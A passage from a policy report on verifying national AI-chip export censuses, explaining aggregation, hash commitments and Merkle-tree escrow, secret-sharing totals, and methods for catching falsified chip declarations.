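Totals that are safe individually can still expose a company when combined. Suppose the number of chips licensed for Malaysia rose from 40,000 in March to 50,000 in June, and only Larch, the invented exporter from earlier examples, had received a license in between. The increase would reveal the size of Larch's order. If BIS withheld the figure for Malaysia but published one for Southeast Asia and one for every other country in the region, anyone could also find the missing number by subtraction. Statistical agencies prevent this by withholding additional figures,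 which would leave more gaps in a census.

Aggregation mainly eases the limits set by the Trade Secrets Act and section 1761(h) of ECRA. The Trade Secrets Act is unlikely to cover a total that exposes no company, and BIS has a decent argument that section 1761(h) doesn't either. Congress already lets the public see aggregate statistics from the annual reports under Public Law 119-34. But ECRA doesn't mention the p-percent rule, so meeting that rule would support BIS's argument but not settle it.

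Other governments can check little from totals. Totals don't show whether two countries counted the same chips or whether a government left out a data center. The method is well tested, but only on statistics whose compilers had no strong reason to lie.

### Committing to records without showing them

If a government publishes a record's hash now, it can prove later that it has not changed the record. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a good hash to the text.

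Hashing a license record would not by itself keep it secret, because outsiders could guess the contents and check each guess against the published hash. Suppose a record contains only the buyer, the chip model and the quantity. With 2,000 plausible buyers, 20 models and quantities up to 100,000, there are 4 billion possible records, and a good graphics card can hash all of them in about a second. A rival that suspected the quantity was 75,000, the figure that appears so often in the China licenses, would have only 40,000 records to try.

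BIS could prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a rival that correctly guessed the buyer, model and quantity could not confirm the guess. Each record needs its own number, because if BIS used the same one throughout, showing inspectors a single record would reveal that number and let them check guesses about all the others.

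A Merkle tree joins many hashes into one. With four records, it works like this:

| Level | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Records | A, B, C and D are the hashes of records 1 to 4, each with its own random number |
| Pairs | E is the hash of A and B together; F is the hash of C and D together |
| Root | R is the hash of E and F together |

BIS publishes only R, called the root. To open record 3, it gives inspectors that record, its random number, D and E. The inspectors calculate C from the record and its random number, F from C and D, and R from E and F. If the result matches the published root, BIS has not changed the record. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three records, because D and E are only hashes. Even with a million records, opening one takes only 20 extra hashes.

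Researchers first developed this idea for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applies it to warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents a version for North Korea. The country might refuse to list its nuclear sites for fear of giving the United States a list of targets, so it would instead publish a root at the start of talks and open its sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

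Their tree has an entry for every point on a map grid of North Korea, 151,200 in all. They expected only 100 to 200 sites, so most entries would commit North Korea to the claim that nothing is there. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, North Korea would have to show whether its declaration included those coordinates. If the declaration left them out, a special inspection would follow. Each entry also has layers, so North Korea could show a site's location first and its inventory just before a visit.

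This design would suit data centers well. If inspectors noticed a large one in Johor, they could ask Malaysia to open the entry for that grid point. Malaysia could first show the number of chips and keep the owner's name hidden unless the inspectors found a discrepancy. A tree of only license records would be less useful, because inspectors who found an unlisted data center would not know which entry to ask for.

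Inspectors would need to open only a random sample of the records. If 50 of 1,000 records were false and inspectors opened 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. With only 10 false records, the chance would drop to about 46%. Neither side should control which records are chosen. The UN's disarmament research institute suggests using public random number generators for a similar task, choosing which missile silos a state should show to be empty (UNIDIR, 2025).

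Sampling protects less when a few records cover most of the chips. BIS approved all 879,868 chips for China in 21 applications, so a sample of five would reveal about a quarter of the applications.

Publishing a root would probably not violate section 1761(h) or the Trade Secrets Act, since nobody could recover a company's data from it, although no court appears to have considered the question. Opening a record, however, is an ordinary disclosure and would need the same legal authority as giving a license file to a foreign government. The Commerce Secretary could limit a national-interest determination to the few records that inspectors select. Exporters might accept this more easily than the transfer of every file.

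The benefit may be greater for foreign data. If Japan gave BIS only a root and a few opened records, a congressional committee could demand and publish only those. If the United States left the agreement, it would keep only what it had already seen. A drawback is that leaks would become more credible, because someone who leaked a record with its random number and the hashes linking it to the root could prove that it was genuine.

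The mathematics is well tested. Web browsers, for example, rely on public logs built as Merkle trees to help detect fraudulent website certificates. Harack and colleagues also recommend commitments for AI agreements, with a small sample opened. But no government appears to have used such an escrow for a treaty declaration, so its use in a chip census is still a proposal.

### Calculating a total together

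Several states can also compute their combined total without any of them revealing its own figure. The simplest method is additive secret sharing, in which each state splits its figure into random-looking parts and gives one part to each participant.

In this invented example, the United States has 500,000 chips to report, Japan 120,000 and the Netherlands 80,000. The countries count in thousands and agree to go back to zero whenever a sum reaches 1,000, as a clock does at 12. Each country splits its figure into three parts, choosing two at random between 0 and 999 and setting the third so that all three add up to the figure. The American parts add up to 1,500, which counts as 500.

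| State | Secret figure | Part for the United States | Part for Japan | Part for the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 321 | 874 | 305 |
| Japan | 120 | 642 | 93 | 385 |
| Netherlands | 80 | 217 | 568 | 295 |
| Sum each recipient announces | | 180 | 535 | 985 |

Each state adds up the parts in its column and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 1,700, which counts as 700, so the states have 700,000 chips in total. Japan received only one part of the American figure, 874, which fits every possible figure from 0 to 999 equally well.

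The total still reveals something. Japan can subtract its own 120 and learn that the other two have 580 between them, which is 16% more than the American figure alone. The total would pass the p-percent rule if p were 10, but not if it were 20. If Japan and the Netherlands pooled their figures, they could calculate the American figure exactly. With only two participants, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's, as Nvidia and AMD could with a published total.

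The last state to announce its sum can work out the total before the others, and could then announce a false sum or none at all. To prevent a state from changing its sum, each state could publish a hash of its sum combined with a random number before anyone announces, but a state could still refuse to announce its sum.

Private set intersection, a more complicated kind of joint calculation, could deal with double counting. It lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest, and some versions reveal only the number of matches. The United States and Malaysia could compare serial numbers this way to find out how many chips they had both counted. But BIS would first have to collect serial numbers for far more chips than it does now.

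Joint calculation is probably the best answer to the Trade Secrets Act's bar on private disclosure. BIS would send Japan one random-looking number and the Netherlands another, and neither country could recover a company's data from its number. BIS could argue that sending these numbers is not disclosure, and Japanese and Dutch officials could argue the same under their own secrecy laws. All three governments would still learn the total, so BIS would have to be free to disclose it. No US court or agency appears to have decided whether sending such numbers abroad counts as disclosure.

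Organizations have used these methods on real data. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction that hid their individual bids. In 2015 researchers in Estonia linked tax and education records this way to study whether students who worked were less likely to graduate. But in both cases the participants lived under one legal system and had little reason to sabotage the calculation. Harack and colleagues mention secret sharing only as a way for several parties to control the licenses that would let AI hardware run, so using it for a census is further from practice.

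States could instead put their records into a sealed computer that releases only the answer. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute piloted a version of this, called confidential computing, with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. The pilot tested AI models, not inventories, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions. Harack and colleagues propose running such calculations in a neutral data center that both sides inspect and guard, but they know of no public solution to some of its security problems.

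### Finding false figures

If the Netherlands had entered 0 instead of 80, the joint calculation would have given 620,000 chips, with no sign of an error. A commitment has the same weakness, because a state can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. With either method, someone still has to compare the figures with real chips.

Even a site visit can mislead inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald report that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly shipped servers to China, then filled a site with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who only matched stickers to a register would have found nothing wrong, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines work.

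They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler could not easily do. Another option is timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, but nobody yet uses either to enforce export controls.

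A census could also get two independent accounts of each sale. If the seller's and buyer's governments each committed to their records before seeing the other's, inspectors could open matching entries and compare them. Larch and its hypothetical Malaysian customer, Straits Compute, would then have to give their governments the same false number to hide a diversion. This check would not work for chips that a country makes and uses at home, such as Huawei chips used in China.

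Finding those chips would depend partly on satellites and intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state could keep every site below that level by spreading 100,000 undeclared chips across 20 sites of 5,000 each, and its root would look the same as an honest state's.
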